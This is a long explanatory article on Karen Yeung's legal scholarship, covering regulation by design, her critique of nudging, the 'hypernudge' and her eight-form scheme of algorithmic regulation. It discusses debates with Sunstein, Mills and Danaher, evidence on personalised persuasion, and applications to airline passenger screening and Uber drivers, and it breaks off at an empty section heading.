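# Karen Yeung on the hypernudge and algorithmic regulation, from King's College London to her AI advisory work

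## Regulation by design and nudging: Yeung's work at King's before 2015

Karen Yeung is a legal scholar who studies regulation, especially how governments and companies use technology to control what people do. Her two best-known articles date from her last years at King's College London. One describes the "hypernudge", the use of data analysis to steer people's choices in a personalised way. The other describes "algorithmic regulation", in which computer systems set standards, monitor behaviour and intervene. Both build on her earlier work about speed humps, seatbelts and cafeteria counters, which asked what changes, morally and politically, when a regulator rearranges people's surroundings instead of telling them what to do.

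Yeung came to Oxford from Australia in 1993 as a Rhodes Scholar and later taught law there for ten years. According to the University of Birmingham's profile, *Professor Karen Yeung*, she took up a chair at King's College London in September 2006 to help set up TELOS, a research centre on technology, ethics, law and society. Roger Brownsword, another law professor at King's, founded TELOS in 2007 and was its first director. Yeung became director in 2012 and stayed until 2018 according to King's, or until the end of 2017 according to Birmingham, where she moved in January 2018.

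TELOS opened with a conference in April 2007, at which Lawrence Lessig gave the keynote. Lessig, an American lawyer, had argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that the design of software can regulate people, as law does. Brownsword and Yeung edited the book that came out of the conference, *Regulating Technologies* (2008). According to a 2010 review of the book, Lessig's scheme gives a regulator four tools (law, social norms, markets and technology), and the regulator does best by adjusting the mix until it produces the desired result. Some contributors disagreed with Lessig, including Serge Gutwirth, Paul De Hert and Laurent De Sutter, who objected that law has a dynamic of its own and that lawyers are not instruments of someone else's programme. Yeung's own chapter, "Towards an Understanding of Regulation by Design", dealt with technology as a regulatory tool.

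### Building the standard into the object

*'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) restates the chapter's central distinction and places it within a general account of regulation. It uses the legal scholar Julia Black's definition of regulation as an "organised attempt to manage risks or behaviour" in pursuit of a publicly stated objective. This definition does not limit regulation to the state or to law. It also includes managing risks, whereas an older definition of Black's covered only attempts to alter other people's behaviour. Yeung argued that the older definition left out designs that reduce harm without anyone having to act differently, as an airbag does.

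On this account, any system of regulation needs a standard, a way of gathering information about whether people meet it, and a way of changing their behaviour when they don't. On a road, the speed limit is the standard, the roadside camera gathers the information, and the fine changes behaviour. The fine depends on the camera's evidence, and the camera would only keep a record if no fine followed. Regulation scholars call this a cybernetic process, after the study of systems that correct themselves by feedback, and the three parts form a control cycle.

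Technology can enter the cycle at any point, but Yeung reserves the term "design-based regulation" for technology that has the standard built into it. A CCTV camera helps to gather information, and a car alarm acts on behaviour by going off when someone interferes with the car. Both help to uphold standards set in law, such as the bans on stealing and breaking in. An ignition lock that keeps the engine from starting until the occupants have fastened their seatbelts contains the standard, so the car would still not start without them if Parliament repealed the seatbelt law.

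Brownsword used the same example in a lecture that Bill Jones reported in SCL's *Regulating Technologies* (2009). Social pressure, the threat of punishment, and a vehicle that will not move until seatbelts are fastened can all produce much the same behaviour. But a driver who faces disapproval or a fine still decides whether to wear a seatbelt, and may do so for good or bad reasons, whereas the driver of the immobilised car has no such decision to make. Brownsword worried that a society that relies heavily on such devices loses the habit of doing the right thing for the right reason. He also put the contrary view, asking why anyone should worry if the devices serve our moral values. That seems a fair question for seatbelts, but the worry becomes harder to dismiss as the devices multiply, and a version of it returns in Yeung's criticism of nudging.

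Her more practical complaint is that fixed designs are blunt. They appeal to regulators partly because they enforce themselves. A speed hump needs no police officer or court and acts on every vehicle that crosses it, so it also slows an ambulance on its way to an emergency, which works against its purpose of keeping residents safe. In the terms of Yeung's 2008 chapter, the design is over-inclusive, since it catches cases that its purpose gives no reason to catch. It can also be under-inclusive, because a motorist who will put up with the jolt, and perhaps some damage to the car, can take the hump at speed.

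Written rules, such as speed limits, also cover more cases than they should, but the people who make and enforce them can allow exceptions. A legislature can exempt emergency vehicles, and an officer can let off a driver who is rushing to a hospital. A speed hump acts on drivers directly, with no official there to excuse them.

In *Regulation by design*, a review of 174 papers, Prifti, Morley and colleagues (2024) still use the speed bump, which treats a reckless driver and an emergency vehicle alike, to illustrate rigid design. They separate such "hardcoded" requirements from "softcoded" ones, which leave people some choice, such as a roadside display that shows a smiling face to drivers who keep to the limit and a frowning one to those who don't. They also point out that familiar criticisms of regulation by design, including rigidity, apply to one family of practices, those that try to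 make users comply. Most of these criticisms don't apply to a design that, for example, gives people clearer information about their privacy. The complaint about bluntness therefore applies to fixed designs but not necessarily to flexible ones. Yeung later emphasised this distinction, since the hypernudge is a design that adjusts itself.

### Fruit in front of the cake

In the same year as the TELOS book, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published *Nudge*, and design became a fashionable subject in government. They started from "choice architecture", the way the setting for a choice is arranged. A nudge is any feature of that arrangement that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing the economic incentives. In their standard example, a cafeteria manager puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake, and customers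 take more fruit even though the cake is still available at the same price.

Experimental psychology explains this. From the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people rely on mental shortcuts, which lead them to depart in systematic ways from the rational calculation assumed in economics textbooks. People often choose without conscious thought and tend to take what is within easy reach or comes easily to mind, so whoever arranges the counter can use that tendency to influence their choices.

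Nudges can have large effects. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites a study of American pension plans in which automatic enrolment, with the right to opt out, raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%. In Denmark automatic contributions raised retirement saving far more than tax subsidies, which produced one extra cent of saving for each dollar spent. Such effects attracted governments with little money. Britain set up a Behavioural Insights Team in the Cabinet Office in 2010, and its director later described nudging as "a softer alternative to regulation".

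Yeung still classes the nudge as regulation by design. A manager who puts fruit in front of cake to encourage healthier eating has built that objective into the counter. Unlike a driver stopped by an ignition lock, the customer can still choose the cake. This makes the criticism that regulation by design is too blunt much weaker, since anyone with a good reason to want cake can take it. An objection to nudging therefore has to rest on other grounds, and Yeung set hers out in "Nudge as Fudge", a 2012 review of Thaler and Sunstein's book in the *Modern Law Review*.

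### "Nudge as Fudge"

The argument starts from an ideal of autonomous choice, in which a competent, informed adult thinks a matter over and reaches a decision she can explain with reasons she accepts as her own. Liberal societies respect such decisions, even foolish ones, because they are hers.

Many nudges are meant to avoid this process. In Verfassungsblog's *Nudging and human dignity* (2015), the human rights lawyer Christopher McCrudden quotes Yeung's statement in the review that they "by-pass the individual's rational decision-making processes". The counter gives the customer no reason to prefer fruit. It relies on her not thinking about the choice, and if she did, she would consider the position of the cake irrelevant.

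Yeung concludes from this that the choice architect manipulates the customer in a way that comes close to deceiving her. He exploits a weakness in how she thinks to get the result he wants. Yeung later summarised such treatment as expressing "contempt and disrespect for individuals as autonomous, rational beings".

The complaint is about the means, so a good purpose does not answer it. Yeung distinguishes it from another common fear, that officials or companies will nudge people towards bad ends. Someone could trust the cafeteria manager completely and share his view about cake, yet still object to his treating people this way.

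Another drawback of nudging is what Yeung calls "the cultivation of inauthentic virtues". Someone whom a government has nudged into a good deed has not acted entirely for her own reasons. McCrudden illustrates this with organ donation. In 2008 a British government taskforce advised against presuming consent to donation unless people opted out. It had heard from recipients who needed to know that donors and their families had given the organs freely. The objection is weaker for a nudge such as placing salad where people will notice it, because few people will feel that the placement makes their choice of lunch less morally worthy.

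Whether the argument applies to a nudge depends entirely on how the nudge works. McCrudden has no such objection to nudges that prompt people to discuss and deliberate, such as a plain warning about sugar. He objects to those that depend on people not quite seeing what is going on, such as moving the cake.

As an example of openness about a nudge, Yeung imagines a notice at the cafeteria door explaining that the staff have displayed the healthier dishes prominently so that customers will be more likely to choose them. She accepts that this may deal with the manipulation, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere. But she expects it to make the nudge less effective, and cites the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that these mechanisms "work best in the dark". She cites no trial of such a notice, and her prediction looks more plausible for some nudges than for others. Automatic pension enrolment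 works largely because people put off paperwork, and a letter telling them they had been enrolled would not obviously change that.

The pension case is also awkward for Yeung in another way. An employee who never opens the letter is enrolled without having deliberated, but under the old arrangement the same employee would have stayed out of the scheme without deliberating either. It is hard to say that automatic enrolment bypassed reasoning that was not going to take place.

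### If someone has to arrange the counter

Defenders of nudging base their main reply on this point. The manager has to put something at the front of the counter, and a pension scheme has to have some default for employees who do nothing. Sunstein made this reply in a post for Verfassungsblog, *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015). He argued that governments and businesses nudge whether they mean to or not, so objecting to nudging as such is pointless, and critics should say which nudge they dislike and why. He added that some nudges serve autonomy by informing people or freeing their time for matters they care about more. He thought a convincing ethical objection was "highly unlikely" if a nudge had a legitimate aim and was fully open to public scrutiny.

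Sunstein conceded that some nudges have illicit aims, such as a rule that counts every voter as a supporter of the incumbent unless the voter states otherwise. He also conceded that manipulative nudges are open to objection, "certainly if people have not consented to them". This second concession covers much of Yeung's argument, because she had objected to nudges that exploit inattention, not to all nudges. She and Sunstein disagree mostly about how many real nudges do this, and about whether making such nudges public is enough to justify them.

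Yeung (2016), in *The Forms and Limits of Choice Architecture as a Tool of Government*, widens the idea of a choice architect to cover a cafeteria manager, a supermarket owner who cuts the price of food near its use-by date, and a gunman who demands your money or your life. These examples illustrate nudging, inducement and coercion respectively. Yeung tests the state's use of each against the special weight that liberal democracies give to individual choice. Each may interfere with a person's freedom in a different way, and needs justification when it does.

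Including the gunman on the list somewhat weakens the reply that shaping people's choices is inevitable. Other people's actions always shape our options, but that doesn't excuse the gunman, and it doesn't excuse a manager either. Deliberately using a setting to get someone to act in a particular way needs justification. Sunstein's side replies that a manager who has read the psychology can no longer arrange the counter innocently, since he knows what each layout will do, and even a random layout would be a choice to let some customers eat worse. This seems right, but it only narrows Yeung's objection. The manager must choose some layout, but he doesn't have to choose one because it works on people who aren't thinking, when a clear label or a direct question would have been enough. Similarly, an employer can require each new employee to answer yes or no to the pension.

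Some critics went further and preferred open compulsion. *The Dark Side of Nudging* (2015) calls Sunstein's programme too libertarian, whereas most critics had found it too paternalistic. On this view, mandates usually work better than nudges and rarely offend personal autonomy. A ban removes an option that a nudge would leave open, but it does so openly, so the people subject to it can argue against it and vote against the government that passed it.

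Liberal theory has no crisp rule for when a change in someone's surroundings counts as interference. In an example Yeung borrows from S. J. White's 2010 conference paper on coercion, if I take the last seat at the bar, you have to stand or drink somewhere else, and liberals see no wrong in that. The gunman plainly does interfere. Rearranging a display of food or information falls somewhere between the two. The 2016 article considered only choice architecture used by the state. By then Yeung and her colleagues at TELOS were also studying Big Data, the large-scale analysis of digital records, which King's College London's page on the centre describes as a source of insight into human behaviour for both online commerce and predictive policing. In online commerce, a company rather than the state arranges the choices, and it can arrange them differently for each customer.

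## The hypernudge article and the dispute over it

Yeung presented an early version of her hypernudge article on 28 February 2015, at a New York University conference on algorithms and accountability. *Information, Communication & Society* published the finished article online in May 2016 and in print in 2017. In it, she argued that much of what internet companies do with personal data is nudging, but so fast, personal and widespread that it deserves its own name.

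### Directions that change with the driver

Yeung's subject is decision guidance, in which software ranks or suggests options and a person chooses. She sets aside systems that make decisions themselves, which she classes as coercive design. A ticket machine, for example, needs no human help once the customer has entered the details, and neither did the software that the payday lender Wonga used to decide on loans. Google's search engine is an example of decision guidance. It may rank hundreds of thousands of pages, with paid listings at the top. Searchers can open any of them, but few look beyond the first page or two of results, so a page near the top is more likely to be chosen, like food at the front of the cafeteria counter.

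Her most detailed example is Google Maps, which runs through the whole control cycle while the car is moving. The standard is the route the software calculates to be best. The software gathers live data on the car's position and on traffic, and tries to change the driver's behaviour by suggesting a turn. If the driver goes straight on instead, the software uses the car's new position to work out a new route and a new suggestion. With a speed hump, by contrast, the standard is fixed once the hump is built.

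The feedback runs in three directions. First, the driver's own behaviour changes the choices she is offered. If she misses a turn, she hears a different instruction, and her growing data profile can shape later suggestions. Second, data goes to the choice architect, Google, which can store it and reuse it for other purposes. Third, trends across all users can change the choices offered to each driver. If traffic slows on a motorway, the software can redirect a driver who is still miles away.

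Yeung calls this kind of nudging the hypernudge and describes it as "nimble, unobtrusive and highly potent". Facebook's News Feed is another of her examples. The average user at the time had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at about 300, so the ranking largely determined which posts users saw. The ranking also adjusted to users' clicks, showing more photographs to people who clicked on them.

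### Whether a hypernudge is a nudge

The speed hump is an awkward choice for this comparison. Thaler and Sunstein's full definition requires a nudge to be "easy and cheap to avoid", but ignoring a hump does not always meet that condition and could even end in a collision. For this reason, the economist Stuart Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, doubted that a hump qualifies and suggested that a sign asking drivers to slow down might be a better example. He seems to be right. Unlike Google Maps, a hump is fixed and carries a penalty for drivers who ignore it. A sign differs from Google Maps only in being fixed, so comparing those two would isolate the feature that interests Yeung.

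Mills also asked what separates a hypernudge from an ordinary nudge, and decided that personalisation was not enough. In one American study, researchers needed only an existing texting system and a short computer script to send school pupils messages about a student-aid form, telling some to start it and others to finish it. The messages went out at intervals and depended only on how far each pupil had got, whereas Google Maps revises its instructions in real time from many streams of data. Mills therefore treated a hypernudge as an arrangement of nudges rather than a kind of nudge, defining hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback".

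This definition explains a puzzle in the original article, which is how a system made up entirely of nudges can fail to count as a nudge itself. A driver who takes a speed hump fast is then done with it, but one who ignores Google Maps keeps getting instructions until she complies or switches it off. Each instruction is easy to refuse, and so counts as a nudge, but the refusals add up to what Mills calls a burden of avoidance. Switching off a navigation app is easy, but someone who wants to escape Facebook's ranking has to give up the social side of the service as well.

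### Motive, deception and opacity

Yeung judges hypernudging by the same liberal ideal of autonomous choice as before, and applies three earlier criticisms of ordinary nudges to it.

The first is that choice architects may have illegitimate aims. Her example is an experiment in which Facebook altered the News Feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether the emotions in their friends' posts would affect what they wrote. Critics called it mass emotional manipulation. Facebook defended it as an attempt to make its content more relevant and engaging, but its chief technology officer later admitted that the company had mishandled the study.

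The complaint about deception comes from "Nudge as Fudge". Yeung now connects it with Frank Pasquale and Oren Bracha's argument that search engines skew their results towards their own interests and so distort people's ability to make informed choices.

The digital version is most clearly worse in its opacity. Anyone can see where the cake is, but Facebook's ranking is complex and secret. Mills reports that in 2013 the engineer in charge of the News Feed algorithm claimed it used up to 100,000 variables. The following year, in a journalist's rough statistical analysis, five variables accounted for 75% of the variation in ranking. The ranking may have been simpler than Facebook suggested, but an ordinary user had no way to find out.

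Google Maps shows very well how a hypernudge works, but it doesn't show what is wrong with one, because it fits the charge of manipulation badly. The driver chose the destination and wants to get there quickly. The software supplies the traffic information she lacks, and it doesn't need to rely on any weakness in her reasoning. Following the directions is a sensible way to pursue her own purpose, much like asking a local.

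That defence depends on Google sharing the driver's aim. Mills cites a report by Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger that Google Maps deliberately sends some drivers on slower routes to collect data about poorly mapped roads. If so, those drivers can fairly complain, because they think they are getting the best route while the company is using them to gather data. Mills counts this as a burden of experimentation, which people bear while the system learns how to steer them. The moral difference lies in whose goal the software serves and whether the user knows it, and the speed or personalisation of the nudges determines neither.

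### Why a click is not enough

Yeung draws on a large body of privacy research to argue that notice and consent, on which data protection law relies heavily, fails in practice. Under this approach, a company tells people how it will use their data and they accept or refuse, so the company can answer critics by saying that its users agreed. But most people neither read nor understand privacy policies, and by one well-known estimate, reading them would take 244 hours a year. People also deal with hundreds of companies, and the harm may build up from many disclosures that each look trivial. Their privacy preferences also shift with default settings and the design of a web page, so a company can use a nudge to get their consent to further nudging.

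Big Data makes the problem worse because privacy principles require a company to state its purpose when it collects data, but much of the value of a large collection lies in uses that nobody has thought of yet. A Microsoft privacy lawyer whom Yeung cites acknowledged this conflict. Longer notices would not solve it, because a notice detailed enough to inform people would overwhelm them, and a simple one would leave out what they need to know. People are also drawn to "free" services, for which they give data instead of money. Yeung cites the behavioural economist Dan Ariely's finding that the word "free" leads people into foolish decisions.

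The Facebook experiment shows how weak such consent can be. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. *PNAS*, which published the study, later printed an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* in which its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that Facebook's practices may not have been "fully consistent" with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. He also noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US federal rules on research with human subjects. Yeung adds that Facebook had probably not thought of the experiment when users accepted the terms, so it could not have told them about it then. It could still have asked for their consent before the experiment began.

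Yeung argues that even if a user validly consents to the processing of her data, that does not give the company permission to deceive her. In Yeung's view, the user has a separate right not to be deceived, which comes from her dignity as a moral agent, and only specific consent to the deceptive technique can waive it. The notice at the cafeteria door is Yeung's model of such consent, though she expected it to weaken the nudge. The evidence on ordinary nudges goes against that expectation. Mills cites several experiments in which nudges still worked after people knew about them, but he knew of no such test of a hypernudge.

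Yeung then considers a harder case, "digital gerrymandering", the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term for a platform's use of data analysis to sway how its users vote. She imagines two notices that Facebook might publish. In the first, Facebook discloses that an algorithm selects the News Feed in ways meant to promote Facebook's commercial success. This is too vague to authorise digital gerrymandering, since no reader would learn from it that Facebook was trying to influence her vote. In the second, Facebook discloses that the algorithm is meant to encourage users to favour the candidates that Facebook favours. Someone who read that and stayed might have given what the bioethicist David Wendler calls second-order consent, meaning consent to the deception itself. But few users would read the second notice either, and Yeung doubts that people who have come to depend on these services are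 free to leave.

### Yeung's turn away from liberal theory

Yeung is most troubled by a less dramatic case. Facebook designs features to keep people logged in longer so that they see more advertising. If Facebook disclosed this properly and users agreed to it, liberal theory would, on her account, have no objection left, but she thinks something would still be wrong.

Yeung draws on the work of Julie Cohen, an American scholar of information law. Cohen argues that networked technologies help to form the people who use them, including how they see the world and themselves, whereas liberal law imagines a self that reasons in the same way whatever its surroundings. If a feed has shaped a user's wants over several years, her agreement to it is weak evidence that it respects her. Yeung compares the relationship with that between a casino and a compulsive gambler, who also gets what he wants. Her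 point has appealed to later philosophers. Simion (2025) argues in *Hypernudging and Predictive Design* that hypernudging turns autonomy from reflective self-determination into "optimized responsiveness".

Yeung draws on the social theorist Shoshana Zuboff to explain who benefits. Under what Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism, power belongs to those who own the means of changing behaviour, as it once belonged to those who owned factories. Factory owners needed their workers and customers, so they had to offer them steady jobs, rising wages and affordable goods. But Zuboff thinks companies such as Google do not depend on the public in this way, and so escape democratic scrutiny. Yeung concludes that societies need enforceable limits on hypernudging and a democratic say in the design of these systems, but she does not specify what the limits should be.

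In *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, the legal philosopher John Danaher (2017) read the article as describing a threat to freedom that had already concerned him for different reasons. He uses "algocracy" to mean the use of data analysis to constrain and control human behaviour. He had worried that such systems would be too opaque for people to challenge, leaving them subject to decisions in which they had no real part. He thought Yeung had shown that the threat can also come from the philosophy of regulation behind the systems, and had described it in terms policy-makers already knew.

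Danaher was not persuaded that liberal theory had failed. He found it "pretty capacious", though he left the argument for another occasion. His doubt looks reasonable, because a liberal who values autonomy can care about how people acquire and keep the capacity for it, and can object to surroundings that weaken that capacity even when people have clicked "accept". Yeung mentions in a footnote that theories of "relational autonomy", which take people's ties to others seriously, might be fruitful. Her argument is effective against versions of liberalism that treat consent as decisive, but not all versions do.

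Danaher later gave more weight to the benefits. His chapter *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* (2020) argues that algorithmic governance can be "both emancipatory and enslaving". According to a summary on downes.ca, such systems can promote freedom by filtering an overwhelming set of choices or by taking over some decisions so that people can think about others. They can also manipulate choices, or make people stay within a system's constraints to avoid interference. Google Maps, for example, could plausibly do some of both.

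### How strong the influence is

Yeung calls the power of hypernudging "extraordinarily strong" but gives no effect sizes. Her main argument is about reach. A speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, whereas Facebook can affect millions of users with a single change, so she rates its power as many orders of magnitude greater. But reach does not measure how strongly a nudge influences each person. A tiny effect on millions of people could matter in a close election, but it would not show that any one of them found the nudge hard to resist, which her comparison with gambling addiction requires.

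The Facebook experiment, Yeung's leading example, had a tiny effect. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) ran it on 689,003 people for one week in January 2012. Some users saw fewer of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and others saw fewer that contained negative words. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. For control groups, a similar number of posts were left out at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what users wrote. Among those who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Kramer later wrote, in a statement quoted in *Everything we know about Facebook's secret mood manipulation experiment*, that the impact was "the minimal amount to statistically detect it".

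This weakens the experiment as evidence of great power, but not the objection that Facebook should have asked users for permission. The experiment is also a poor test of hypernudging, because the software filtered posts by the words in them and was not designed to learn what would influence a particular user.

Interviews suggest that people don't rely entirely on algorithmic advice. Festic (2020), in *Same, same, but different!*, compared how internet users deal with search engines, recommendations and similar tools when they look for information, shop, socialise and relax. The research involved about 60 interviews in Switzerland, according to a conference report on snurb.info, and in every area people considered offline sources more important than online ones. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, an introduction to a journal issue that included Festic's article, noted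 that "perhaps surprisingly" users do not follow recommendations blindly. But only the few who were aware of the risks had strategies for coping with them, and Festic found a significant lack of knowledge about algorithmic selection outside information services. Interviews also can't settle how much algorithms influence people, because people can't report an influence they haven't noticed.

Experiments and viewing records can give a better estimate of this influence. Netflix's recommendations accounted for 80% of nearly 97 billion viewing hours, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), but many viewers would have found the same programmes, or others, without personalised help. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) used data on two million American users to estimate that engagement would fall by 12%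 if Netflix recommended popular titles to everyone instead. It would fall by 16% with random recommendations and by 4% with the kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier.

The researchers, most of whom worked for Netflix, estimated these figures with a statistical model that they checked against a randomised experiment. A 12% difference is worth a great deal to the company and supports Yeung's belief that personalisation is powerful. Most of the gain came from matching titles to the right people rather than from displaying them. Whether this serves viewers or traps them depends on whether they are glad of the extra hours, and Zielnicki and colleagues declined to make precise claims about that.

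In politics the measured gain from personalisation is smaller. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults in which chatbots tried to change participants' political opinions. Some chatbots had information about the participant, such as their starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling the chatbot to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

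Yeung's hypernudge draws on a profile of the person, but it also adjusts as it goes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that advantage may come from responding to what the person has just said, although a conversation also has room for more facts. Personalisation can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), a study of appeals for donations, reports that personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of two experiments, while appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both.

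*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of hidden, continuous adjustment, and also the smallest. In it, 24 people in virtual-reality headsets talked to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupils at each turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the adaptive version 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Over the whole experiment, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of the conversations with sensing and 26% of those without. Some of the difference may come from the instructions rather than the sensing, since the ordinary version had neither.

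Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the sensing. The gap in ratings then shrank to 0.33 points, perhaps partly because the disclosed conversations always came last. Wei and colleagues found no clear evidence that the effect on opinions also shrank, but they had so few participants that they could easily have missed it. If a larger trial confirmed the pattern, it would weaken the case for relying on notice and consent, because people who knew about the sensing would think less of the persuader but still change their minds.

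## Algorithmic regulation: the definition, the eight forms and their tests

The hypernudge article left out systems that make decisions themselves. Yeung covered them in her next article, "Algorithmic regulation: a critical interrogation", which she submitted to the journal *Regulation & Governance* in August 2016. The journal published it online on 31 July 2017 and in print in December 2018, so other authors cite it with either year. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly had already used the phrase "algorithmic regulation" in the title of a 2013 chapter, and was among those promoting algorithms as a way to make government more efficient. Yeung was more wary, and wrote that she wanted to "identify what is at stake in the rise of algorithmic power".

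### A fixed goal and a changing system

Yeung defines algorithmic regulation in one long sentence, which Orrù (2022) quotes almost in full in *The European PNR Directive as an instance of pre-emptive, risk-based algorithmic security*. It begins with decision-making systems that regulate some area of activity in order to "manage risk or alter behaviour". This is Julia Black's idea of regulation again. Yeung uses "decision-making" broadly, to include systems that only recommend.

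The next part of the definition requires the system to keep generating knowledge by computation, which rules out a one-off statistical study, however much it influences policy. The system must collect data continuously and in real time, directly from the many changing parts of whatever it regulates. Google Maps meets this condition because it follows cars as they move, but a council's annual count of cars at a junction does not.

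The system then uses this knowledge to check whether its own operations need to change. If they do, it changes them automatically or prompts someone to change them.

Finally, algorithmic regulation systems serve a goal that somebody has set in advance. Ulbricht and Yeung later described such systems as "dynamic in form, yet rigid (albeit programmable) in purpose". Google Maps, for example, may change the route repeatedly during a trip, but it does not assess whether the trip is worth making.

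The clause about the goal separates regulation from algorithms' many other effects on society. A dating app may change how people in a city meet, but under this definition it regulates them only if someone set out to influence them. Gritsenko and Wood (2022), in *Algorithmic governance*, quote a rival definition by Michael Latzer and Noemi Festic that covers "intentional and unintentional steering effects". An advantage of Yeung's narrower definition is that there is always someone to hold responsible. But applying it requires finding a clear goal, which later proved difficult.

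### Two options at each of three stages

Yeung sorted these systems into eight forms, using two options for each of the three parts of the control cycle. The standard can be fixed, like a speed limit, or adaptive, changing as data come in. When gathering information, reactive systems use historic data to detect what people have done, while pre-emptive systems use it to predict what they will do. To change behaviour, a system can carry out its decision automatically or recommend something to a person.

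| Standard | Information | Changing behaviour | Illustration (not from Yeung's article) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Historic data | Automatic | A speed camera linked to software that issues fines |
| Fixed | Historic data | Recommendation | |
| Fixed | Prediction | Automatic | |
| Fixed | Prediction | Recommendation | |
| Adaptive | Historic data | Automatic | |
| Adaptive | Historic data | Recommendation | |
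| Adaptive | Prediction | Automatic | Bank software that learns spending patterns and blocks payments it rates as probable fraud |
| Adaptive | Prediction | Recommendation | Google Maps, when it forecasts the quickest route |

A hypernudge combines an adaptive standard with a recommendation, so it can take two of the eight forms, one reactive and one predictive. Google Maps arguably takes both, since it reacts to a missed turn and also forecasts traffic.

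The speed camera fits the table better than it fits the definition. It collects data continuously, but a camera that enforces the same limit every day does not obviously refine its own operations. It may still qualify, because the definition requires refinement only "if necessary", which could cover a system with nothing to refine. If such systems were excluded, some of the fixed forms would have very few examples.

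Each of the three choices raises a different worry. If a standard keeps adapting, people cannot easily find out what it requires of them. Orrù sees this as a threat to the idea that people are moral agents who can adjust their conduct to rules they understand. A system that predicts may treat someone badly for something she has not done and might never do. When a system acts automatically, as the speed hump does, nobody is there to hear an excuse. Yeung's article connected such worries with existing criticism from lawyers and from scholars of regulation, surveillance and data. It also described algorithmic regulation as a kind of "surveillant-driven social sorting", in which an organisation watches people to divide them into categories and treat them accordingly.

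### Air passengers

Security researchers soon applied the scheme to passenger name records, the details that travellers give airlines when they book and check in. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send these records to a central unit in each country, usually run by the police. The unit compares the records with criminal databases and scores each passenger against risk criteria, which it keeps secret and may change at any time. Officers check high scores by hand before selecting passengers for further examination.

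Orrù finds that this system is reactive when it looks for a wanted person in a database and pre-emptive when it scores passengers. She imagines a passenger who buys a ticket shortly before the flight, pays in cash and checks in 30 kg of luggage for a three-day trip. All of this is legal, but together it might resemble the behaviour of someone who does not intend to fly back. One system therefore takes at least two of Yeung's forms. This is only a small problem for the scheme if researchers classify each part of a system separately.

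Orrù built on work by Lena Ulbricht, a researcher in Berlin, who in 2018 used Yeung's three stages to study the German parliament's debate on putting the directive into law. Taking the stages one at a time helped her identify the political choices behind the system. It also showed her that politicians had argued about individual rights but had missed other issues, such as the danger that machine learning would discriminate against some passengers. Ulbricht thought Yeung's concept left out the symbolic value of big data to governments that want to promise security.

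The German bill also shows how much human work a recommending system can involve. It provided for 628 new posts, including 371 at the Federal Office of Administration and four at the data protection commissioner. Ulbricht could not observe how these people would use the system, because the government and security agencies turned down her many requests for information.

It is also unclear how well the system works. The European Commission's first review, in 2020, was positive, but according to Orrù it did not report the number of passengers given extra screening, the number of arrests that followed or the number of false alarms. Yeung's scheme classifies systems by how they operate, so an effective system and a useless one can have the same form.

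### Uber drivers

In *Extending the framework of algorithmic regulation* (2020), Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht applied a revised version of the scheme to Uber. They renamed the three stages representation, direction and intervention, and divided each further so that researchers could compare cases in more detail. The term "representation", which replaced "information-gathering", reflects research on how numbers and categories help to order the society they describe. For example, Uber chose to describe a driver's work by her average rating.

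Uber presents itself as a neutral go-between. According to *Control and coordination through algorithms* (2020), a summary of the study by the researchers' own Weizenbaum Institute, drivers gain some freedom over when and where they work, but the app also sets their rewards, collects customers' ratings of them and uses its screen design to influence what they do. A conference paper in *Critical Issues in Science, Technology and Society Studies* (2018) gives examples. The app suggests a route without disclosing the reason for it. When a driver tries to log off, it may tell her that demand is high and add, "Make more money, don't stop now!" The paper explains this as an appeal to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

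In Yeung's scheme the route and the message are both recommendations, and the message is much like a hypernudge. But Uber also measures drivers' behaviour and can exclude them from the platform. As Ulbricht and Yeung summarise the study, these measures make it "almost impossible in practice" for drivers not to comply. A suggestion from a company that can end your work is much closer to an instruction than a suggestion from a navigation app is. The scheme distinguishes software that recommends from software that acts, but it doesn't cover what happens to people who decline a recommendation.

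Wu (2026), in *The New Architecture of Control*, a study of management in the gig economy, questions another part of the scheme, the distinction between fixed rules and systems that learn. Wu argues that the difference is technically real but unimportant for the control of workers, because software replaces a human supervisor in both cases. A fixed rule may show a worker fewer jobs once she crosses some threshold, while a learning system may adjust her chances of seeing each job according to her past performance.

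This distinction is close to Yeung's between fixed and adaptive standards. Wu seems right that the worker may feel much the same effect from both, but the difference still matters when she wants to object. A company can tell her what a fixed threshold is, and she can show that she never crossed it or argue that it is unfair. If the system keeps adjusting the odds, there may be no stable rule for her to dispute.

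### Flags that are not quite sanctions

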